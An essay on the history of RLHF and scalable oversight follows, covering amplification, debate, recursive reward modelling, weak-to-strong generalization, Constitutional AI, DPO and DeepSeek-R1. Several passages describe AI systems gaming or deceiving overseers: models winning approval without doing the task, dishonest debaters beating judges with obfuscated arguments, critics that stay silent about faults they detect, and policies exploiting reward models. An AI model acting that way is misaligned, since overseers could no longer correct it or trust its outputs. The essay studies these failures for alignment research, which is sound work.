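Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitation learning (training on demonstrations) worked nearly as well. In a footnote he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called these guesses wild, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

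Oliver Habryka was baffled by the claim about the bottom line. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. In his view, ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano replied that three other things mattered more than RLHF: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, it was easy to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He expected a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect. As evidence, he said there were only modest differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models that OpenAI sold through its API. OpenAI had trained only the second by reinforcement learning against a reward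 model.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. As another commenter explained, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on outputs that people had rated highly, which some researchers count as a kind of RLHF. The comparison therefore tests the choice of training algorithm more than the value of human feedback. The two models may also have differed in their other training data.

InstructGPT offers a better test, and its results partly support each of them. Training on demonstrations produced a large share of the improvement, as Christiano would expect. But labellers preferred the final model to the one trained on demonstrations almost three-quarters of the time, so "nearly as well" is a generous description of the demonstration model. The InstructGPT paper, which Christiano co-wrote, also describes RLHF as helping users more than a hundredfold increase in model size. Fedus's remark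 about conversational data fits Christiano's emphasis on dialogue, but OpenAI used dialogues in both the demonstrations and the rankings, so the remark can't show which of the two mattered.

Other commenters disagreed about how much the chat interface mattered. One thought that a free and convenient website explained most of the excitement, and that a journalist or investor would have been just as impressed by a model built from imitation and clever prompts. Another had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

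Habryka's other reason for crediting RLHF was control. He thought good demonstrations would be much harder to produce, and that earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said controversial things. A few weeks later he pointed to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was openly hostile to some users. Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, the next best method had produced something no company could sell. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One suggested that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but does more to prevent terrible ones, which would make average quality a poor guide to RLHF's commercial value. This seems plausible, but the Sydney example depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained it.

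They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the same thing. Habryka noted that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF by the time of ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which helps his case. Christiano answered that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because of GPT-3, and would have built this or something equally good. Habryka thought that Schulman cared about safety and could have been talked out of it, which Christiano doubted. Schulman put usefulness first in his account on TalkRL, which favours Christiano. But he also said that his team had adapted its method from earlier work on human preferences, so he might have taken longer without it.

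The $10 billion looked less extreme once Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, including spending inside Google, Microsoft and other large companies. He put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, which one commenter found far too high. On that definition, ChatGPT had raised investment by 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. Christiano had objected earlier that if every important event had such a large effect, the effects would add up to far more than the whole variation in investment. He then corrected himself, because the variances add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each shift it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

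Christiano guessed that OpenAI would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks if it had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does, and he worried about Google and Microsoft racing each other. These estimates are for the ChatGPT release, so they aren't directly comparable to the few days Christiano estimated for his own work. Relating them requires estimating how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF and how much sooner RLHF arrived because of Christiano.

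Neither man based his numbers on a model that anyone could test. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half in February 2023, after reading that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history. That growth is good evidence that the product mattered, but it doesn't show how much was due to RLHF and how much to the free website. Other companies later adopted RLHF, but they had all seen ChatGPT succeed, so their adoption doesn't show what they would have done without it.

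According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, Schulman said that a small team with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, a lack of money or computing power did not hold ChatGPT back, and an idea worth billions can go unused for years. That weakens Christiano's assumption that others would soon have filled the gap, although a team in 2018 would not have had the hindsight.

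## Supervising answers that people cannot check alone

The people who trained InstructGPT and ChatGPT could usually read an answer and tell whether it was good. Christiano's team at OpenAI expected this to stop working as models improved, and by late 2020 the team was putting 60% of its effort into tasks too hard for people to evaluate. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they aim to let people supervise outputs that they couldn't judge reliably without help.

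In his 2019 slides, Irving illustrated the problem with a graph of the reward a person would predict and the actual reward, both plotted against the strength of an AI system. The two lines match up to human level and diverge beyond it. Past that point, a system trained on people's judgements can get better at earning approval without getting better at the task. Human level depends on the task, so a model might pass it in summarising novels long before it does in planning a city.

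Irving proposed that AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He listed three closely related methods, called amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. Papers on all three had appeared in 2018.

### Three ways to help a judge

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the choice between two transit designs to explain why ordinary feedback isn't enough. People's judgements of the designs may be far from the best possible, and learning from how real transit systems turn out would mean waiting ten years for each new example.

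In amplification, a person splits the question into easier ones for the model, such as which network would be more useful to passengers, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each. The model answers these separately, and the person weighs the answers and decides. Developers then train the model to predict the person's decision directly from the original question. With the improved model's help, the person can answer harder questions in the next round.

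At first the model's answers are useless, so the person in effect works alone, and the model learns to answer the questions that the person can answer unaided. It then learns to answer those that the person can answer with its help, and so on. The model can keep learning as long as the person and several copies of it do at least slightly better together than one copy does alone. The person's values affect the result through how they combine the answers, for instance in how much disruption they would accept for a shorter journey. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they choose subquestions and combine answers.

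Christiano and his co-authors tested this on five mathematical puzzles. In one, the task was to work out where an item would end up after many repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. The system could look up the result of a single shuffle. It split a question about 32 repetitions into two questions about 16: where the item would be after the first 16, and where an item starting from there would be after another 16. A model that had learned to answer for 16 could therefore supply both answers needed for 32.

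Amplification learned all five puzzles almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, but without correct answers to the full questions. It used 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training used tens of millions of solved examples. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can split up a messy question like the one about trams.

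Debate uses an opponent in place of subquestions. Two copies of a model, usually called Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Alice might argue for trams because they carry more people at rush hour. Bob replies that the route crosses a bridge too weak for them. Alice says that the city strengthened the bridge last year, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking one engineering report. Neither copy has to defend a particular answer, and both may choose the same one. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

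A full comparison of the two networks would contain thousands of points and replies, but the judge hears only one chain of them. That can be enough if both sides play well, because each will attack the weakest point in the other's case. This reasoning depends on the central claim of *AI safety via debate*, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The paper's arithmetic example shows why a short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,598 prime numbers below a million, which is 100 too many. To defend the total, she has to give one figure for the numbers below 500,000 and another for the rest, and at least one of them must be wrong. Bob identifies a wrong figure, and Alice splits it in the same way. After about 20 rounds, she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures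 add up and test whether that one number is prime.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, makes this more general. Replace the judge with a fast program H, and write H(q, x, y) = 1 when it accepts Alice's statement x about question q after Bob's reply y. Alice can win a two-move debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each extra turn adds another "for some" or "for every" and so extends the range of problems that perfect players can settle. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the range becomes PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. That is almost certainly far more than H could solve alone, or could check from a single written answer.

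Amplification can also solve any problem in PSPACE in theory, but debate can solve some problems in fewer steps. A debate can find the best of 1,000 possible routes in two moves, because Alice names a route and Bob can beat her only by naming a better one. With amplification, a person who can compare two routes at a time needs about ten levels of subquestions.

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to judging finished work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a series of agents, each of which helps people evaluate the next. Suppose the city wants an agent to design the whole network. The developers first train helpers on narrower jobs that people can check, such as estimating the cost of one line or forecasting its passenger numbers. People use the helpers' reports to judge complete designs, and the developers train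 a reward model on those judgements, which they then use to train the design agent. The design agent could later help people judge a transport plan for the whole country.

This approach relies on evaluation being easier than production, as when someone reviews a research paper they couldn't have written. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, but Leike and his co-authors thought that also asking for an explanation would usually make evaluation the easier task again. The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody assigns a helper to check wheelchair access, the design agent may sacrifice it for something that people do score. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger ones in the next.

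### Summaries of novels

Wu and colleagues gave the first large demonstration on real text in 2021, using novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. A single version of GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context from the story so far.

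Labellers compared pairs of summaries at each level. To judge a summary of a long section, they read the shorter summaries that the model had worked from, not the book itself. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if labellers had read the whole book first.

The researchers tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which it had seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. The best model with 175 billion parameters got 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for more than 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were much better on average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events.

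Some of the faults came from splitting up the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model had only the passage, so it reported a marriage proposal. Splitting can also lose a theme. If an author hints at a growing resentment in 50 places, each hint may be too small to mention in the summary of its passage, and the higher-level summaries, which are written from those summaries, will then omit the resentment too. Wu and his co-authors suggested that a model could learn how to divide a task instead of following a fixed rule, but they doubted that this would solve every such case.

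The project also produced discouraging results on accumulating mistakes. Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the model's work on any of the separate steps. Training on the whole structure worked no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them, and the last model trained on the whole structure was noticeably worse than the one before it. One likely reason is that the inputs to the higher levels are the model's own summaries, which change whenever the model does.

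The same trained labellers supplied both comparisons and demonstrations, so the two kinds of data could be tested fairly against each other, which OpenAI had not done in 2020. For summaries of single passages, 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better than demonstrations alone. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as demonstrations. Training on comparisons therefore helps even when the demonstrations are good, although the advantage seems to appear only once the model is fairly good.

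### Evidence and criticism

A model can also make its answers easier to check by supplying evidence. Christiano and Beth Barnes, a researcher whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, suggested the project that became *WebGPT* (2021). It gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to collect references, so that labellers could check its claims without doing their own research. Labellers preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

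*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that had to quote its sources word for word. Within a special syntax for quotations, it could only produce text copied from a document it had retrieved. Raters then decided whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Answers passed both tests for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that needed longer explanations. When the model could decline the third of questions it was least sure of, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

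Support is a weaker standard than truth, since a genuine quotation may come from a page that is wrong. The quotations were still useful for Irving's larger plan. He told AXRP that every debate has to end in facts the judge can check, and that there are too few facts that everyone already knows. Exact quotations greatly increase the number of facts the judge can check.

Models can also help people by looking for faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and others at OpenAI showed labellers critiques written by a model and asked them to list what was wrong with an answer. The labellers found more faults than they did alone, and edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. They took a little longer, mainly because they had more to write down. Most of the extra faults were minor, and many were omissions, but labellers also found more of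 the serious ones and gave the answers lower ratings.

The researchers acknowledge that the model may mostly have made the labellers more careful, since it had learned to write critiques from the same group. That is useful, but less so than helping people find faults that none of them could have found alone. The researchers also found signs that models could detect faults they didn't mention. For example, a model might correctly rate one answer below another but fail to write a critique explaining why.

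Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained partly on programs into which labellers had inserted mistakes. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, labellers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and caught about as many bugs as it did alone, which is a good reason to keep a person involved for now.

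### Judges who know less than the model

It is difficult to test whether people can supervise a superhuman model because nobody has one. Cotra's sandwiching proposal was one way to address this, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) carried out a simple version at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts answered exam questions from many fields, and questions about long stories that they had no time to read properly. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. With its help, they did better than both the model alone and people without it. The researchers marked the answers against an existing key in place of the experts in Cotra's proposal.

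This experiment shows that people can sometimes get good information out of an unreliable assistant. But it did not test an assistant trained to win the participants' approval. Such training rewards a model for exploiting weaknesses in people's judgement.

Debate is meant for a model that tries hard to win. Researchers usually test it by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. The 2018 paper did this with pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the picture and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. The table gives the judge's accuracy.

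| Pixels revealed | Chosen at random | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar did much worse after committing to a particular digit, even though the researchers counted a picture as a win for the liar if it could have won with at least one of the nine wrong digits. Making a debater commit to a claim at the start prevents it from changing that claim when the evidence contradicts it.

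By 2024, language models were good enough for a more realistic test of debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue about a story that the judge couldn't read, using quotations that a program had checked. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which partly answers the fear that training models to persuade people will simply make them better liars.

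*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, tests debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. It compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can question it. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information but was less able than the debaters.

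That pattern matters because a superhuman model would mainly be better at reasoning, and could not always point to a hidden text. The digit and story experiments both replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", in the 2018 paper's phrase. They are good evidence that debate can draw out facts, but much weaker evidence that it can help a judge follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

Most of these debates used existing models with little or no training in debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model to win debates about passages of text against copies of itself. The judge, another language model, became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a lone consultant to be persuasive did not make the judge more accurate, so the gain seems to come from having an opponent.

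Using weak models in place of people may be misleading. In the 2026 experiments on human judges, debate helped people, but not weaker AI models, correct their judgements, so poor results with model judges may understate what people could do. Even after a debate, though, those people were wrong on more than 40% of the questions. The 2018 paper also raised the concern that people show belief bias, the habit of accepting an argument because its conclusion is familiar. It suggested using several judges, training them, or finding out which subjects people judge badly and avoiding those.

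By 2022 Irving had come to think it was a mistake to keep the judge silent until the end of the debate, because people need to ask questions and say what they have understood so far. Filan pointed out that letting the judge speak would also teach the debaters how to manipulate that particular judge. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe with a malicious debater whose only handicap was a poor understanding of people.

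### Students that outperform their supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI's Superalignment team, examines what happens when the supervisor gets no help. It uses a small model in place of a person and a large one in place of a superhuman system. The small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers fine-tune the large model on those labels. The large model may learn to reproduce the mistakes, but if it already represents the task well from pretraining, the labels may be enough to show it which task to do.

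The researchers compared the large model's score with two others. The lower one is the small model's own score, and the upper one, the ceiling, is what the large model achieves when trained on correct labels. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or half the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would recover none of it. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 78 and the ceiling is 80, a one-point change in the student's score moves the result by 50 percentage points.

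When GPT-4 was fine-tuned on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on standard language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers even when they differed from the labels raised this to nearly 80%, and the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-3.5. The method worked much less well for training a reward model on the comparisons used for ChatGPT, which was the tested task closest to supervising an assistant.

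Burns and his co-authors acknowledged that their experiment differs from the real problem. A superhuman model might be very good at predicting human mistakes because it has read so many, and so might copy its supervisors more faithfully than GPT-4 copied a small model. The pretraining text also contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, while nobody has written examples of superhuman work. In addition, developers can't calculate the recovered gap on the tasks for which they would most want to know it, because computing the ceiling requires correct labels.

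Later work has tried to improve the supervisor as well as the student. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak models, token by token, into a better source of labels, and reports gains on both unfamiliar data and data like the training set. Combining supervisors helps most when they make different mistakes, since people who share a misconception would still pass it on.

### Arguments that nobody can check

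Amplification and debate both assume that a model can lay out its reasons in steps. Irving noted in 2019 that this is difficult even for simple statistics. A debate of the kind used for the primes needs about 33 rounds to settle the average height of everyone on Earth from individual heights, because it takes that many halvings to get from seven billion people to one.

Irving found a shorter method that uses random sampling. If Alice states an average height of 1.6 metres and the system picks a random person who is 1.5 metres tall, Alice loses (1.6 − 1.5)² = 0.01 points. Over many draws, she loses the fewest points by stating the true average. Irving was less sure how to handle a forecaster who says it feels like rain. The feeling may come from thousands of past days, none of which would persuade a judge. He sketched a debate over what a model trained on those days would predict, but the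 debate would have required an impractical amount of computing.

He was still concerned about this in 2026, when he told 80,000 Hours that people and models both solve many problems by guessing and then writing a convincing rationalisation. A judge who reads that explanation is not checking how the answer was produced.

A more serious problem arises when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Irving's 2019 slides contain an early version of this problem. Alice says that there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob could find one. Bob says that he can't find one but that some may exist. His failure is good evidence for Alice's claim only if he is very capable, and the judge has no reliable way to tell whether he is. Making Alice and Bob equally strong doesn't solve the problem, because a black swan may be too hard for either of them to find.

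Barnes then met the same problem in experiments at OpenAI, where human debaters argued about physics questions in front of judges who didn't know the answers. She found several ways for dishonest debaters to win and changed the rules to stop each one, until she found one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater would give what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long and complicated argument that contained a mistake, though neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest debater would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

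This problem doesn't show up in the original theory, which gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which Irving co-wrote, instead limits how long the honest debater may compute. For problems that fit its rules, the debater who argues for the correct answer still always has the higher expected payoff. This covers questions that people could in principle answer by following a known procedure for a very long time, but not answers that a model reaches by intuition.

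In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed the remaining problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The second debater can express doubt about a complicated argument without locating the mistake, and the first has to show that those estimates are wrong. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. Many sound arguments are stable, but a long mathematical proof is not, since one false step can invalidate it.

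Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that researchers still had no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that amplification and every other form of scalable oversight would probably run into the same problem at some level above human ability. Experiments may not reveal the problem in advance, because current models can't yet sustain an obfuscated argument long enough to defeat an honest debater.

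The large AI companies are nevertheless relying on parts of this research. Irving described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as combining training models to have a good character, using models to help supervise models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He believes that since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 they have also trained models on tasks without clear right answers by having a model judge the results, though he hasn't worked at any of them in this period. He thinks this method works for a while but eventually fails.

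## Written principles, AI feedback and checkable rewards

Having models judge other models' work, a practice Irving described in 2026, goes back to research from 2022. Until then, most labellers had only been asked which output was best. That year, DeepMind also asked labellers whether an output broke a specific written rule, and Anthropic used a model instead of labellers to apply written principles. Later methods removed the separate reward model or replaced judgement with a test that a computer can run. Most of these methods require less work from labellers, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good output.

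### Rules judged one at a time

A labeller who picks the better of two replies doesn't say why. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) split good dialogue into 23 rules in ordinary language to get more specific judgements from labellers. They used the rules to train DeepMind's Sparrow, which could look up evidence with Google. For example, Sparrow should not claim to have a body, offer medical advice or make threats.

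Labellers still compared replies, but DeepMind also gave them one rule and asked them to talk the model into breaking it. Labellers then judged whether it had. DeepMind fitted two reward models to these answers and used the scores from both in training. One predicted which reply people would prefer, and the other took the text of a rule along with the conversation and predicted whether the reply broke that rule.

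When people tried to make Sparrow break the rules, it did so in 8% of conversations. The same underlying model, guided only by a prompt, broke them about three times as often. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time.

Labellers also agreed more when the questions were narrow. Glaese and colleagues compared their specific rules with a single general rule against harm, and one measure of agreement between labellers was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one. This is consistent with what OpenAI's researchers suspected in 2019, that they disagreed about summaries because the question was vague.

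Sparrow's rules did not prevent bias, and on some tests of stereotyping the training made it worse. Labellers judge one conversation at a time, but some biases appear only across hundreds of replies. For example, a model can usually assume that a doctor is a man without breaking a rule in any single reply. According to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot*, DeepMind regarded Sparrow as a proof of concept that was not ready for release. The method also saved no labour, since people wrote the rules and judged whether the model followed them.

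### A model in the labeller's place

*Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's attempt to make its assistant less evasive without human judgements of harm. The "constitution" was a list of principles, with 16 for each of two stages.

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will help with almost anything. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers prompted it to identify what was harmful about its reply, and it answered that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the reply, it advised against doing this. The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite up to four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, on 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of those prompts and a model generated the rest.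 Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference to how harmless the rewritten replies were. In one example, about stealing from a grocery store, the first rewrite removed the harmful advice. The fourth critique was that mentioning the law might be too intense for young children, although nothing suggested that the user was a child. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, which is a weak justification if that reasoning is often wrong.

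In the second stage, a model makes the comparisons. It receives a conversation, two possible replies marked A and B, and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become the label, so the label reflects how strongly the model prefers one reply. The rest of the method is ordinary RLHF. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied more than 40% of the total.

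Letting the judge reason step by step before choosing made it more accurate but also far too confident, because its reasoning usually ended by stating which response was better. The researchers therefore limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 98% preference implies a reward gap of log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, while a 60% preference implies a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

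Crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI feedback were less harmful than the one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained on AI feedback were almost never evasive, but when Anthropic trained them for too long, they became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

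This comparison is biased in favour of AI feedback. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. It had collected the human comparisons used in training without that instruction, and the researchers acknowledged that those comparisons had probably rewarded evasiveness. A fair test would have required new human comparisons collected under the new instruction. The experiment still shows that a model with a page of principles can do a job for which Anthropic had previously collected tens of thousands of human judgements.

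Written principles let developers change how they want a model to behave at little cost. When the model sounded too accusatory, the researchers reworded some principles and generated new labels. Cost mattered outside the large companies too. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a 2023 post about the principles for its chatbot, notes that reviewing even a sample of outputs takes more time and money than many researchers have.

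Anthropic also warned that if training needs fewer human judgements, a developer can release a model whose outputs few people have looked at. The researchers admitted that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group of people should eventually choose them again.

### Direct preference optimisation

Constitutional AI still needed a reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to learn from comparisons without either. They began with the formula for the best attainable policy, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Developers normally have a reward and want a policy. Turning the formula round gives the reward for which a policy π would be the best one:

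r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here ρ is the starting model, as before, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible output, which is impractical. But a labeller compares two outputs for the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between their rewards. The Z term is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. The loss for one comparison is then

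loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen|x) / ρ(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / ρ(rejected|x) ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the gap into a probability. This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy's own log ratios in place of the scores. Minimising it makes chosen outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely, and the adjustment is largest for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. When the researchers removed that weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

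In the earlier example, rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 gave a 69% chance that a labeller would prefer the first summary. To make the same prediction at β = 0.1, the log ratios have to differ by 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds of the policy generating the first summary rather than the second must therefore be about 2,980 times what they were in the starting model, which is the same shift that fully successful reinforcement learning would produce.

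The method, known as DPO, made this kind of research much cheaper. The kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI used keeps several networks in memory, including the policy, the starting model and the reward model, and generates new text throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the starting model, and learns from a fixed set of comparisons. A small group could download a public set instead of hiring labellers. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than reinforcement learning did, and did at least as well at summaries and single-turn dialogue. Later in 2023, the company Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that it had trained with DPO in a few hours on answers that GPT-4 had rated.

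Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so it misses the improvement that Anthropic had found from collecting fresh comparisons of a better model's replies. With public data, the outputs may not even come from the model that the developer is training. Rafailov and colleagues suggested first fine-tuning the model on the preferred outputs to reduce this mismatch. DPO also does nothing to improve the comparisons, so if labellers prefer long answers, the policy will learn to write them, just as it would with a reward model.

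### Feedback during pretraining

Human preferences are usually applied only after pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate insults and private addresses along with everything else on the web. Fine-tuning then has to suppress them, which is difficult because large models tend not to forget their training data. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, proposed applying preferences from the start. Deleting all the bad text would leave the model with less to learn from, so they looked for ways to train on it without teaching the model to imitate it.

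"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares five methods, of which conditional training was the best overall. A program scores each sentence, or each line of code, and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model trains on all the text and learns which kind follows each marker. When people use the model, it always starts writing after a "good" marker.

The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training. The model remained about as good at other language tasks. Adding the markers only in the last half of training, after ordinary pretraining, reduced toxicity much less.

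Despite the title, the scores in these experiments came from a classifier for offensive comments, a detector of personal information and a checker of Python style, not from human labellers. These tools can all work on one sentence or line at a time, but judging whether a summary misses the point requires the whole summary and the article. The models had 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. A developer who changed the preferences would also have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage, whereas Anthropic could reword a principle. The results are a good argument for marking or removing text that almost nobody wants, but a weaker one for teaching finer preferences during pretraining.

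### Answers that a computer can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, and the result can serve as the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the best-known example of training on such rewards in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without demonstrations. On mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and on programming problems it ran tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because it expected the policy to exploit one during long training.

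For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model can't learn from them, so developers have to find problems the model solves some of the time.

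R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning and to recheck its steps, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, because the reward did not discourage either.

The released model, R1, needed more than checkable rewards. DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples, some of them tidied up by human annotators, and added a reward for keeping to one language. In the last stage, it brought back reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to a fuller account published in *Nature* later in 2025, DeepSeek used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the policy began to exploit them if training went on longer. An earlier DeepSeek model,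 rather than human labellers, had made the helpfulness comparisons. R1 is therefore good evidence that developers can do without most human comparisons in mathematics and programming, but DeepSeek still wanted some model of people's preferences for everything else.

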